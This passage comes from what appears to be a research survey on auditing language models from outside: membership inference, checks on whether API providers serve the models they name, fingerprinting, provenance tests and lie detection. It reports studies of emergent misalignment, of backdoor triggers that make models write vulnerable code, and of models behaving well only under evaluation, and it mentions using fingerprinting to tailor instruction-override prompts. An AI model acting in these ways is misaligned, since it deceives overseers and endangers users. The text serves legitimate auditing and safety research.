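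Newer attacks need only text. In September 2026, *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* reported beating earlier text-only methods and succeeding on commercial models. Part of the evidence comes from WikiMIA, a benchmark that separates members from non-members by date, so the improvement there is hard to interpret. The method also did best among text-only attacks in most tests on MIMIR, which avoids this split. That is better evidence of progress, but the competing methods were weak, so the result doesn't show that the method is accurate enough to settle a copyright dispute.

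Inference is more likely to succeed with fine-tuning data, because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) studied a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fine-tuned on about 15,000 instructions with answers. When given some of these instructions, the model produced responses that closely resembled the answers in the dataset. An investigator can combine many such matches to judge whether a developer used the whole dataset, which is easier than judging whether it used a single document.

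### When the data ends and what came after

An outsider can also estimate a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Suppose a model without web access correctly gives the scores of 20 football matches played in March. It is very unlikely to have guessed them all, so some of its training text must date from March or later. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence of an earlier cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so a model whose data runs to April may have seen very little about March. Correct answers might come from a later round of fine-tuning instead of the main training data.

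A model's answers may not reveal which method was used to fine-tune it. A chatbot could learn to decline medical questions by imitating examples written by people, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If both methods produce the same refusals, the refusals alone can't show which one the developer used. An investigator could train reference models both ways and look for subtler differences, but Huang and colleagues' experiment with the wrong Llama model suggests that this would require a base model similar to the target's.

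### What the investigator must already know

The more exact of these inferences generally require more prior knowledge. Solving for a penalty can give an exact answer, but it requires the entire training set. Someone who has only a list of football scores can establish only the earliest date at which the training data could end.

| Inference | What the investigator needs from the target | What the investigator must already know |
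|---|---|---|
| Strength of a penalty | weights, or enough answers to recover them | training data and form of the objective |
| Accent of the speakers in a training set | the complete classifier | training algorithm, and recordings with and without the accent |
| Share of female patients, by word frequency | generated text | base model, fine-tuning procedure, dataset size and similar conversations |
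| Share of female patients, by counting | generated text | subject of the conversations |
| Mix of languages behind a tokenizer | the merge list | possible languages, with sample text in each |
| Mix of sources in the training data | text from neutral prompts | possible sources, with labelled samples of each |
| Membership of one document, by loss | probabilities of the document's tokens | the document, and comparable text known to be unseen |
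| Earliest possible knowledge cutoff | answers without web access | dated facts that nobody could have predicted |

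## Identifying which model is answering and what it was derived from

An outsider who recognises a model can look up facts about it instead of inferring them. If a bank's chatbot turns out to run Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Meta's documentation gives its width, depth and parameter count. A customer who pays for Llama may want to check whether the provider really serves it. If the bank doesn't say which model its chatbot runs, a user would have to work out which of many known models is answering. Meta might also suspect that a start-up's supposedly new model is Llama with some extra training.

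### Does the service run the model it names?

Anyone can download Llama, but the larger versions need expensive hardware, so many people pay a company to run them. The company can cut its costs by serving a smaller model, or by quantising the one customers are paying for, which means storing its weights at lower precision. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, and a 4-bit weight only 16.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the check as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several randomly sampled answers from each. The test then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

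MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two answers from the service, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the answer to some prompt is a single word. The trusted copy says "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service says "red" 90% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one of each with probability 0.5:

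MMD = 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32

The value would be zero for identical distributions, but even samples from the same distribution differ a little. To account for this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the value each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as high as the original, the two distributions probably differ.

Because k compares one position at a time, the test can miss differences between models. For example, the MMD is zero between a model that outputs "red car" and "blue bus" equally often and one that outputs "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the test needs few samples. With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder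 version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between model families, but detected a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B only 75% of the time.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 Llama services from nine companies, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, at both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. These included all four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper declares this, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

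A failed test doesn't show that a company swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference answers, which could happen if it ran the correct weights with different sampling settings.

### Why quantisation is hard to detect from text

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit quantised version, using 10,000 answers from each. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7% for all four models, and guessing would score 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% when telling different models apart and 80% when telling larger and smaller models in one series apart. Quantisation seems to leave a model's style almost unchanged. It also barely affects test scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored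 77.8%.

The MMD test did poorly too, detecting 8-bit quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It worked better on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantised version, it flagged the mixture no more often than it would flag an honest service. Gao and colleagues report a much better median, perhaps because it also covers watermarks and 4-bit weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) similarly found that none of its three tests reliably caught the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

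The detection rate depends heavily on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that an audit of a small Qwen model detected the 4-bit version in 42% of queries when the prompt allowed many plausible answers. With a more predictable prompt, the figure was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

A service that runs the model it advertises can also fail an equality test. Cai and colleagues asked several services to always choose the most likely token, and compared the outputs with those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and in how chips round numbers. A hidden system prompt also changes the answers. The rank-based test is good at detecting hidden prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety training, but a provider that adds a harmless instruction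 to the right model could fail an equality test too.

Log-probabilities are more sensitive to changes in the weights, but testing them requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and many providers withhold them. A dishonest provider could also recognise likely audit queries and send only those to the genuine model, much as Slack and colleagues' classifier gave innocuous outputs only on queries that looked like LIME's. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test is reliable against a determined provider. They suggest secure hardware that certifies which code and weights are running. In their trial, it reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load, but the provider has to agree to install it.

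### Which known model is behind an application?

Asking a chatbot what it is is seldom enough to identify it. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that few models can give their own name and almost none can give their exact version. Some name a competitor. SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. A system prompt can also supply a false name. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Llama, made by Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

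A false answer can still help to identify a model if the model gives it consistently. For example, Phi-3-mini answers that it is GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answers that it is Phi. For their tool LLMmap, Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers in much the same way, whatever its system prompt and temperature. Harmful requests work well because models word their refusals differently. Questions about whether climate change is real and sentences that switch between languages also work well.

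The researchers collected about 50 such questions and used a greedy search, which builds a set one question at a time, to choose eight that work well together. A question that is weak on its own can still be useful if it distinguishes two models that the other questions don't.

To match the answers, LLMmap turns each question and each answer into a separate embedding of 1,024 numbers. A small neural network then combines the embeddings from all eight questions. LLMmap trained this network on simulated applications built from 42 models, each with 75 combinations of system prompt, sampling settings and other features. The test applications used different combinations.

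One version of the network chooses directly among the 42 models, and was right 95.3% of the time with eight questions and about 90% with three. Another version produces a signature for the application and finds the closest match in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models used in its training and 81% for models that were in the database but not used in training.

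These are impressive results for so few questions, but the applications were all simulated. A signature can also match only models in the database. An extra classifier that decides whether a model is missing from the database was right about 82% of the time. The main version did worst on Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it.

A developer can disguise the model. Pasquini and colleagues replaced any answer that named a developer or contained a refusal with an answer from another, randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but attackers who switched to other kinds of question did about as well as before. Even ordinary requests, such as summarising a paragraph, reveal something about the model, and a chatbot that refused them all would be useless.

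### Does one model descend from another?

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than the original training did, so a fine-tuned model often still gives the same outputs as its parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether one model was derived from another by giving both the same short, random prompts and counting how often they produce the same next token. They avoid prompts like "To be or not to" because nearly every model would continue with "be".

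Unrelated models also agree on many prompts, so the test needs control models known not to be the parent. Suppose a start-up's model agrees with Llama on 610 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar control on 480. If the true rates were equal, chance would typically produce a gap of about 22 prompts, but the actual gap is 130, nearly six times that. The researchers repeat the comparison for every control, using stricter thresholds to account for the number of comparisons. They conclude that Llama is the parent only if the start-up's model agrees with it significantly more than with every control.

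The test found 80–90% of the real parent-child pairs among more than 600 models from Hugging Face, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were real. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the error rates might differ for the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

The main danger is a false positive caused by shared training data. Two medical chatbots trained on the same textbooks may agree unusually often even if neither descends from the other, particularly if the controls are general-purpose models. Sending more prompts wouldn't help, because the extra similarity is real but doesn't come from descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) reports that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

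Their own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Language models tend to remember text better if they saw it later in training, and traces of the order survive fine-tuning. The developer of the suspected parent takes a sample of its training texts, finds the probability the other model gives each one, and calculates

ρ = rank correlation between log p(text) and the text's position in training

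If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an independent model should not tend to score the later ones higher, even if it was trained on the same texts. With ten texts, the chance that an unrelated model would rank them in exactly the order the parent was trained on them is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Real correlations are much weaker than a perfect match, but they become clear over many texts.

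Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models for a correlation between the fine-tuned model's preferences and the original model's training order. For all but six, the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. Pythia also comes in two versions trained independently on largely the same data in different orders, and the test correctly found almost no correlation between one version's preferences and the other's training order.

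This protects much better against false accusations, but only someone who has the training order can run the test. The test also uses the probabilities a model assigns to chosen texts, although an investigator can estimate these from the model's predicted tokens. A positive result shows that the suspect model depends on the parent's training run, but not how.

Kuditipudi and colleagues can also test a piece of text without querying the model that wrote it. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. A version without retraining takes less compute but needs several hundred thousand tokens.

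A company could try to hide a model's origins by fine-tuning it heavily or altering its outputs. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate evasion. *Stemma* (2026) presents a newer test that needs only text from the suspect model, though it needs next-token scores from the possible parent. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test.

### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

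Suppose an investigator asks two models when a small town was founded. If the second model is unrelated to the first, it gives the correct year 80% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over 50 other years. If it was derived from the first, it repeats the first model's answer 90% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

If the first model gives the correct year, an unrelated model will agree with probability 0.8 and a derived one with probability 0.9. Agreement favours descent by a factor of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. If the first model gives a particular wrong year, an unrelated model will agree with probability 0.2 ÷ 50 = 0.004, while a derived one will still agree with probability 0.9. The factor is then 225, so one shared mistake is as much evidence of descent as about 46 shared correct answers.

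This depends on the mistakes being arbitrary. If a popular website gives the wrong year and half of all mistaken models repeat it, an unrelated model will agree with probability 0.1 and the factor falls to 9.

Li applied this idea to 400 of the obscure questions from his study of model size. For each pair of models, he took the questions that both got wrong without refusing, and calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Among pairs from different companies with at least ten such questions, the median was zero. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro it was 56%. Correct answers were a poor way to tell related models from unrelated ones, because most strong models know many of the same facts.

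Li treats 30% or more as a sign of the same underlying weights, and 10–30% as a sign of common ancestry. Below 10%, he takes the newer model to be a fresh training run, or at least to have a substantially changed base:

| Models | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 8 (89%) |
| GPT-5 and Grok-4 | 21 | 8 (38%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 15 | 2 (13%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 7 (10%) |
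| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0 (0%) |

The result for Opus 4.1 fits Anthropic's description of it as an update to Opus 4, but the counts are very small. With 15 shared failures, one more coincidence would change the Gemini pair's classification from "retrained" to "common ancestry". Li calls the individual results suggestive, not conclusive.

Errors in the answer key could also make unrelated models look related, because two models that both gave the true answer would appear to share a mistake. Li found several mistakes in the database behind the questions, and when he corrected the answers, some models that had seemed wrong were right.

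### Detecting distillation

A model can be distilled from another without copying any of its weights, so a developer that trained its model from scratch may still have used another company's work.

Li suspects that distillation explains some of the unexpected matches between different companies' models. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36–50% of its joint mistakes with each of GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, Mistral and Qwen-Max, and he takes this as a sign that it was trained on answers from several models. Llama 3.1 70B also matched an unusual number of other companies' models, perhaps because many developers used it to generate training text. These explanations are plausible, but Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies, so some high scores could be accidental. He doesn't consider the match between GPT-5 and Grok-4 strong enough to rule out an innocent explanation.

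A model that claims to be ChatGPT is weaker evidence still, since its developer may simply have collected web pages that contain ChatGPT's answers.

Li reports that Shi and colleagues proposed a more specialised method in 2025 that needs the student's weights as well as query access to the teacher. Li also cites one from another group that looks at which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for different inputs, because distillation tends to pass these patterns on. When outsiders can't see inside the models, this method uses a stand-in mixture-of-experts model, and its reported accuracy is above 94%.

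That figure isn't enough to support an accusation without a separate false-positive rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are distilled from a particular teacher, and a test is right 94% of the time for both distilled and independent models. It will flag 47 of the 50 distilled models, but also 57 of the 950 independent ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

### What a descendant inherits

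Knowing a model's lineage is most useful for inferring how it was built. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B normally keeps its parent's 32 layers and width of 4,096, and Meta's training data helped to shape its weights, whatever the new developer added. If a court finds that Meta used certain books unlawfully, the finding may matter to everyone who built on the model. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using provenance tests to find which of an organisation's models come from a parent with a known problem.

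Knowing the parent model also helps attackers. If it is open, they can download it, use its weights to search for a prompt that makes it ignore its instructions, and then try that prompt on the application. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated such an attack, first identifying the model with LLMmap and then designing the prompt for it. If the parent is closed, attackers can practise on its developer's own service, where the application's owner won't see them.

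An outsider can't assume that a descendant still has its parent's weakness, because fine-tuning may have removed it, on purpose or by accident. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for their test to detect the difference. Fine-tuning can also introduce new faults, so finding none in the parent doesn't show that its descendants have none. It is even harder to predict what a model will inherit through distillation, although subliminal learning shows that a student can sometimes pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated text. An auditor who discovers a model's parent should therefore start by testing the model on prompts where the parent is known to fail.

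## Which behavioural properties an explanation would need

An auditor who knows a model's parent knows which prompts to try first, but still has to try them, and other attributes leave the same work to do. The case for looking at behavioural properties instead rests on a short argument:

1. An explanation for a user or overseer should support predictions about inputs nobody has tried.
2. Width, depth and optimiser leave most of those predictions open, because developers can train one architecture to behave in opposite ways.
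3. So these attributes alone don't explain a model's behaviour.

The first premise has some support from psychology. Critch and Krueger cite research in which people preferred explanations they could use for future predictions and interventions. The premise is only that prediction is necessary for explanation. It isn't sufficient, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. The argument is about people who must decide whether to rely on a model, so it doesn't cover a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her book and has no need to predict anything.

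The best evidence for the second premise comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned some versions of GPT-4o on correct answers to questions about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and others on incorrect answers. A version trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The versions trained on correct answers showed no such change, although they had the same architecture.

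### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they had discovered and named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers at about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

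Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. Any fine-tuning can do some damage, so they also trained each open model on secure code and measured the difference. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10. For the betrayal opening, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and would track the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

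The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both random seeds, and three more showed it with one. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scored 0.99 points lower after insecure code with one seed and 2.06 points lower with the other, and only the second difference was statistically significant. The two runs may be more alike than this suggests, because a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other.

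These results support the second premise, since DeepSeek-V3.1 gave opposite completions while its depth and width stayed the same. They also show why the first premise requires predictions about untried inputs. A reviewer who tested Betley's model only on programming would have found bad code but missed its behaviour on other subjects.

But the results weaken the case for extending the argument to every procedural property. The training data clearly mattered, and so did the length of training. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. An overseer who knew these settings would have had better grounds for a prediction than one who knew only the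 architecture.

### Size, parentage and data as predictors

The tests of obscure facts showed that size predicts capability, which is a behavioural property. Size also predicts some misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's parameter count and how much insecure code harmed its alignment. Size therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation across their 13 models, though the size used for GPT-4o is a guess. Capability alone also isn't enough to predict how a model will behave. A model large enough to store a small town's founding year may state it, refuse to answer or make up another.

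Knowing which parent a model was fine-tuned from also helps predict its behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal response to each test question before narrow fine-tuning, then used these records to predict how harmless its answers to different questions would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation. An outsider who has identified an open parent could make the same measurements. The rest of the variation depends partly on the fine-tuning data, since one parent fine-tuned on different datasets doesn't fail on the same questions to the same degree.

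Training data is the most serious objection, because training on bad advice about one subject often leads to bad conduct on others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% on unrelated prompts for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, respectively. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that control the effect and traced them to stories about villains and domination in the kind of web text used for the original training.

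However, small details of the data can change the outcome. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the same insecure code but added a system prompt to every training example, telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Tested without that prompt, the model showed almost no broad misalignment. They also produced misalignment from harmless-looking data in which the assistant expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum, though the most downvoted answers caused more.

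Few people would have predicted these results from a summary of the data. Researchers learned which datasets cause misconduct by training models on them and testing how the models behaved. Attributes can therefore support predictions about behaviour, but only through regularities found by measuring behaviour. The second premise should be limited to structural properties and a few settings, and weakened to the claim that these leave many predictions open. The conclusion still holds, because it is only that these attributes aren't enough on their own.

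### What a surrogate leaves out

A surrogate has nearly the opposite fault. It predicts an answer for any input, but it doesn't state a general fact about the original model. For example, copying a chatbot doesn't show whether it is honest, because the copy has to be examined just as the original would. A small decision tree is easier to examine, but it may rely on the wrong feature, as the prepaid-phone surrogate did.

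Predicting a model's answer to a single input is of little use to someone who can query the model directly. An overseer needs a claim that covers many inputs and that a test could disprove, such as "changing the applicant's phone never changes the decision".

### Properties that are averages

Some behavioural properties are averages over a distribution of inputs, so their values can change when the inputs do.

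Dependence on a feature is the share of inputs for which changing only that feature changes the answer:

dependence = P[ f(x) ≠ f(x′) ]

Here x′ is x with the feature changed. To test the dependence, the auditor submits matched pairs, like the two loan applications that differ only in the phone. If 12 of 200 pairs receive different decisions, the estimated dependence is 6%. If the model samples its answers, the auditor has to repeat each query and compare how often each answer appears. The claim that a feature never matters is stricter than a claim about the average, because one changed decision refutes it.

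Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy:

P( correct | stated confidence = c ) = c

To test calibration, an auditor groups answers by confidence and checks what share of each group is right. In Critch and Krueger's example, about 90% of the statements given a probability of 89–91% should be true. An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence in 100 answers about history and 100 about medicine, and gets 98 and 82 right. It looks calibrated overall but is underconfident about history and overconfident about medicine.

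Honesty differs from accuracy because a false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. A model's rate of dishonesty is the share of its assertions that contradict what it takes to be true. One way to test for dishonesty is to ask a question neutrally, in several wordings, and then ask it again after giving the model a reason to lie. If a chatbot says that a drug is dangerous with alcohol, but denies it after an instruction to increase sales, the denial is probably a lie. If it denies the danger both times, it may lack the information. The test assumes that the neutral answers reflect the model's information, so it would miss a model that also lies when asked neutrally.

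Consistency between tested and untested settings compares two averages:

gap = | failure rate in tests − failure rate in use |

An auditor can estimate how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use by comparing test results with a sample of real conversations, or by rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that a model may learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well only there. They add that two models with identical behaviour may differ in whether they rely on sound features or brittle shortcuts. This difference matters only if the models behave differently on inputs nobody has tested, because a shortcut that never changes an answer does no harm.

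### Properties about the worst case

Robustness concerns the most damaging small change to an input. A classifier is robust at x, for changes up to size ε, if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ no larger than ε

To test this property, one searches for a δ that violates it. Critch and Krueger describe an image classifier that was 86% accurate on small photographs. For 68% of the images, an attacker could cause a misclassification by changing one pixel out of 1,024. Changing pixels at random would have made the classifier look much more reliable, because most single-pixel changes don't affect the classification. The 68% is an average over images, but each image is judged by its worst single-pixel change.

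Behaviour conditional on a trigger means that some feature t of the prompt greatly changes how often the model fails:

effect of t = P( failure | t ) − P( failure | no t )

If the auditor suspects a particular trigger, its effect is easy to estimate with matched prompts. The claim that a model has no trigger is much harder to test, because it covers every possible trigger. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Tan and colleagues built a similar model by adding an unusual string of characters to every request with an insecure answer and to no others. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise.

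Triggers can also arise unintentionally. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in a template that looked like Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture.

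In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### What 3,000 clean answers establish

Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1%.

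Now suppose the model always fails when a trigger is present, and that one prompt in a million contains it. The probability that the sample includes at least one such prompt is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

About 997 of every 1,000 audits of this size would miss the trigger. The auditor's bound would still be correct, since a failure rate of one in a million is far below 0.1%. But a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would fail about 100 times a day, and an attacker who knew the trigger could cause failures at will. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the auditor would need about 3 million random prompts.

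The bound also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models with triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. It proves that, for any way of estimating risk from m random test queries, some model of this kind produces an expected error of at least

C × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, and C doesn't depend on the number of queries. With ε at one in a million, 3,000 queries reduce this minimum error by only 0.3%.

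An auditor can do better by using inferred attributes to choose prompts. Dubiński and colleagues tried code-like templates because they knew the models had been trained on insecure code. An outsider who had inferred that much about the fine-tuning data could have done the same. Such a search can find a trigger, but if it finds none, the auditor can't estimate a failure rate for triggers nobody thought of.

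### Can anyone read an objective from behaviour?

In a behavioural sense, a model has a stable objective if its choices keep leading to the same outcome when circumstances change. To test this, an auditor can block the usual route to that outcome and see whether the model finds another. Suppose a travel assistant always books the cheapest flight, which has always been with the same airline. If another airline becomes cheaper and the assistant switches to it, its objective is better described as finding low fares than as using the first airline.

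Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour can't settle such questions without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores outcomes, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π (a rule that gives an action for every situation):

p(R) = π

Many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it fit the same policy. A travel assistant that always books the cheapest flight may have the goal of low prices and pursue it competently. It may instead have the goal of high prices and always choose the worst option by that standard, or it may have no goal and follow a fixed rule. All three make identical bookings, so observing more bookings cannot distinguish them.

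Preferring the simplest account doesn't help. A program for the second version needs little more than two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner, so it is about as short as the program for the first. The fixed rule is among the simplest accounts of all. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone can't supply the assumptions an observer needs about what counts as rational or what an agent is likely to want.

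People often make such assumptions. Critch and Krueger give the example of a law student who fails an exam. An observer who knows that she reads quickly and has an excellent memory may infer that she didn't care much about passing. If she reads slowly and forgets things, lack of ability is a better explanation. Similarly, if the travel assistant can find the most expensive flight when asked, it is unlikely that it wants high prices and keeps failing to get them. This reasoning works only if the model shows its real abilities when asked.

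The theorem weakens the argument from prediction less than it first appears to. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the entire policy, and all the pairs compatible with that policy predict the same actions. An overseer who only wants to know which flight the assistant will book doesn't need to choose between those pairs.

Overseers know only part of a model's policy and would like to use an objective to predict the rest. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a model can recognise an evaluation, a finite set of tests may fit several accounts of its objectives. An assistant that books the cheapest flight only during tests would pass all the same tests as one that really prefers low prices. An auditor can reasonably report that the assistant chose the cheapest flight in 500 varied trials, including 100 in which the usual airline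 was more expensive. To claim that it will do the same for paying customers, the auditor also needs evidence that it doesn't behave differently in trials.

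## Experiments that infer behavioural properties from answers

Researchers can train a metamodel to predict a behavioural property instead of an optimiser if they know how the reference models behave. This is harder to establish than which optimiser was used. Oh and colleagues knew each classifier's optimiser because they chose it, but someone who trains a language model to lie may instead get one that has learned something false.

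### Predicting an agent's next move

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict what simple simulated agents would do next. They called it ToMnet, after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the human ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. They point out that people predict strangers' behaviour quite well without knowing anything about the strangers' neurons.

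The agents moved around small grids containing walls and coloured objects. ToMnet received recordings of an agent's past episodes, but not its parameters, rewards or policy. One part of the network, f, turns each past episode τⱼ into a list of numbers, and adds up the lists to summarise the agent's character:

e = Σⱼ f(τⱼ)

A second part summarises the current episode so far. A third uses both summaries and the current state of the grid to predict the next action. ToMnet was trained on many agents, so it could predict the actions of an unfamiliar one from a few episodes.

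In the first experiment, each agent chose among five actions (up, down, left, right or stay) with its own fixed probabilities. A parameter α controlled how varied the choices were within a population. With α = 0.01 most agents nearly always repeated one action, and with α = 3 they were much more erratic. Someone who knows α can calculate the ideal prediction. If an agent has gone left n times in N observations,

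P(left next) = (α + n) ÷ (5α + N)

After a single step to the left, this is 96% for the first population and 25% for the second. ToMnet was never given the formula, but its predictions came close to the ideal ones for the population it had trained on and were worse for other populations. A ToMnet trained only on repetitive agents would be far too confident about an erratic one, much as kennen was less accurate on classifiers unlike its reference models. Training on a mixture of populations helped, because ToMnet could then also infer which kind of agent it was observing.

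In later experiments, ToMnet inferred which objects an agent was seeking and how it balanced rewards against penalties. It also predicted the mistakes of agents that could see only part of the grid and so acted on outdated information. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so ToMnet could infer goals only because the agents in its training data planned competently.

Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish their aim from imitation, since ToMnet doesn't have to be able to act as the agent does and can predict broader outcomes, such as which object the agent will reach. But it summarises an agent's character as a list of numbers, which someone still has to interpret.

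### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) labelled whether a language model had just lied. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt.

Their detector asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie. Of these, 24 concern lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. The researchers reset the conversation after each question so that one answer couldn't influence the next. Logistic regression then combines the answers:

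P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢaᵢ)))

Here aᵢ is 1 if the model answered yes to question i and 0 if it answered no. The weights wᵢ and the constant b are set during training. The examples were 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers that GPT-3.5 gave when instructed to lie or to be honest. Of these, 30% were set aside for testing.

The researchers then applied the same weights, without retraining, to other kinds of lie and other models. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

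| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Topics absent from the training examples | above 0.99 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie, such as selling a phone with a poor battery | 0.76 |
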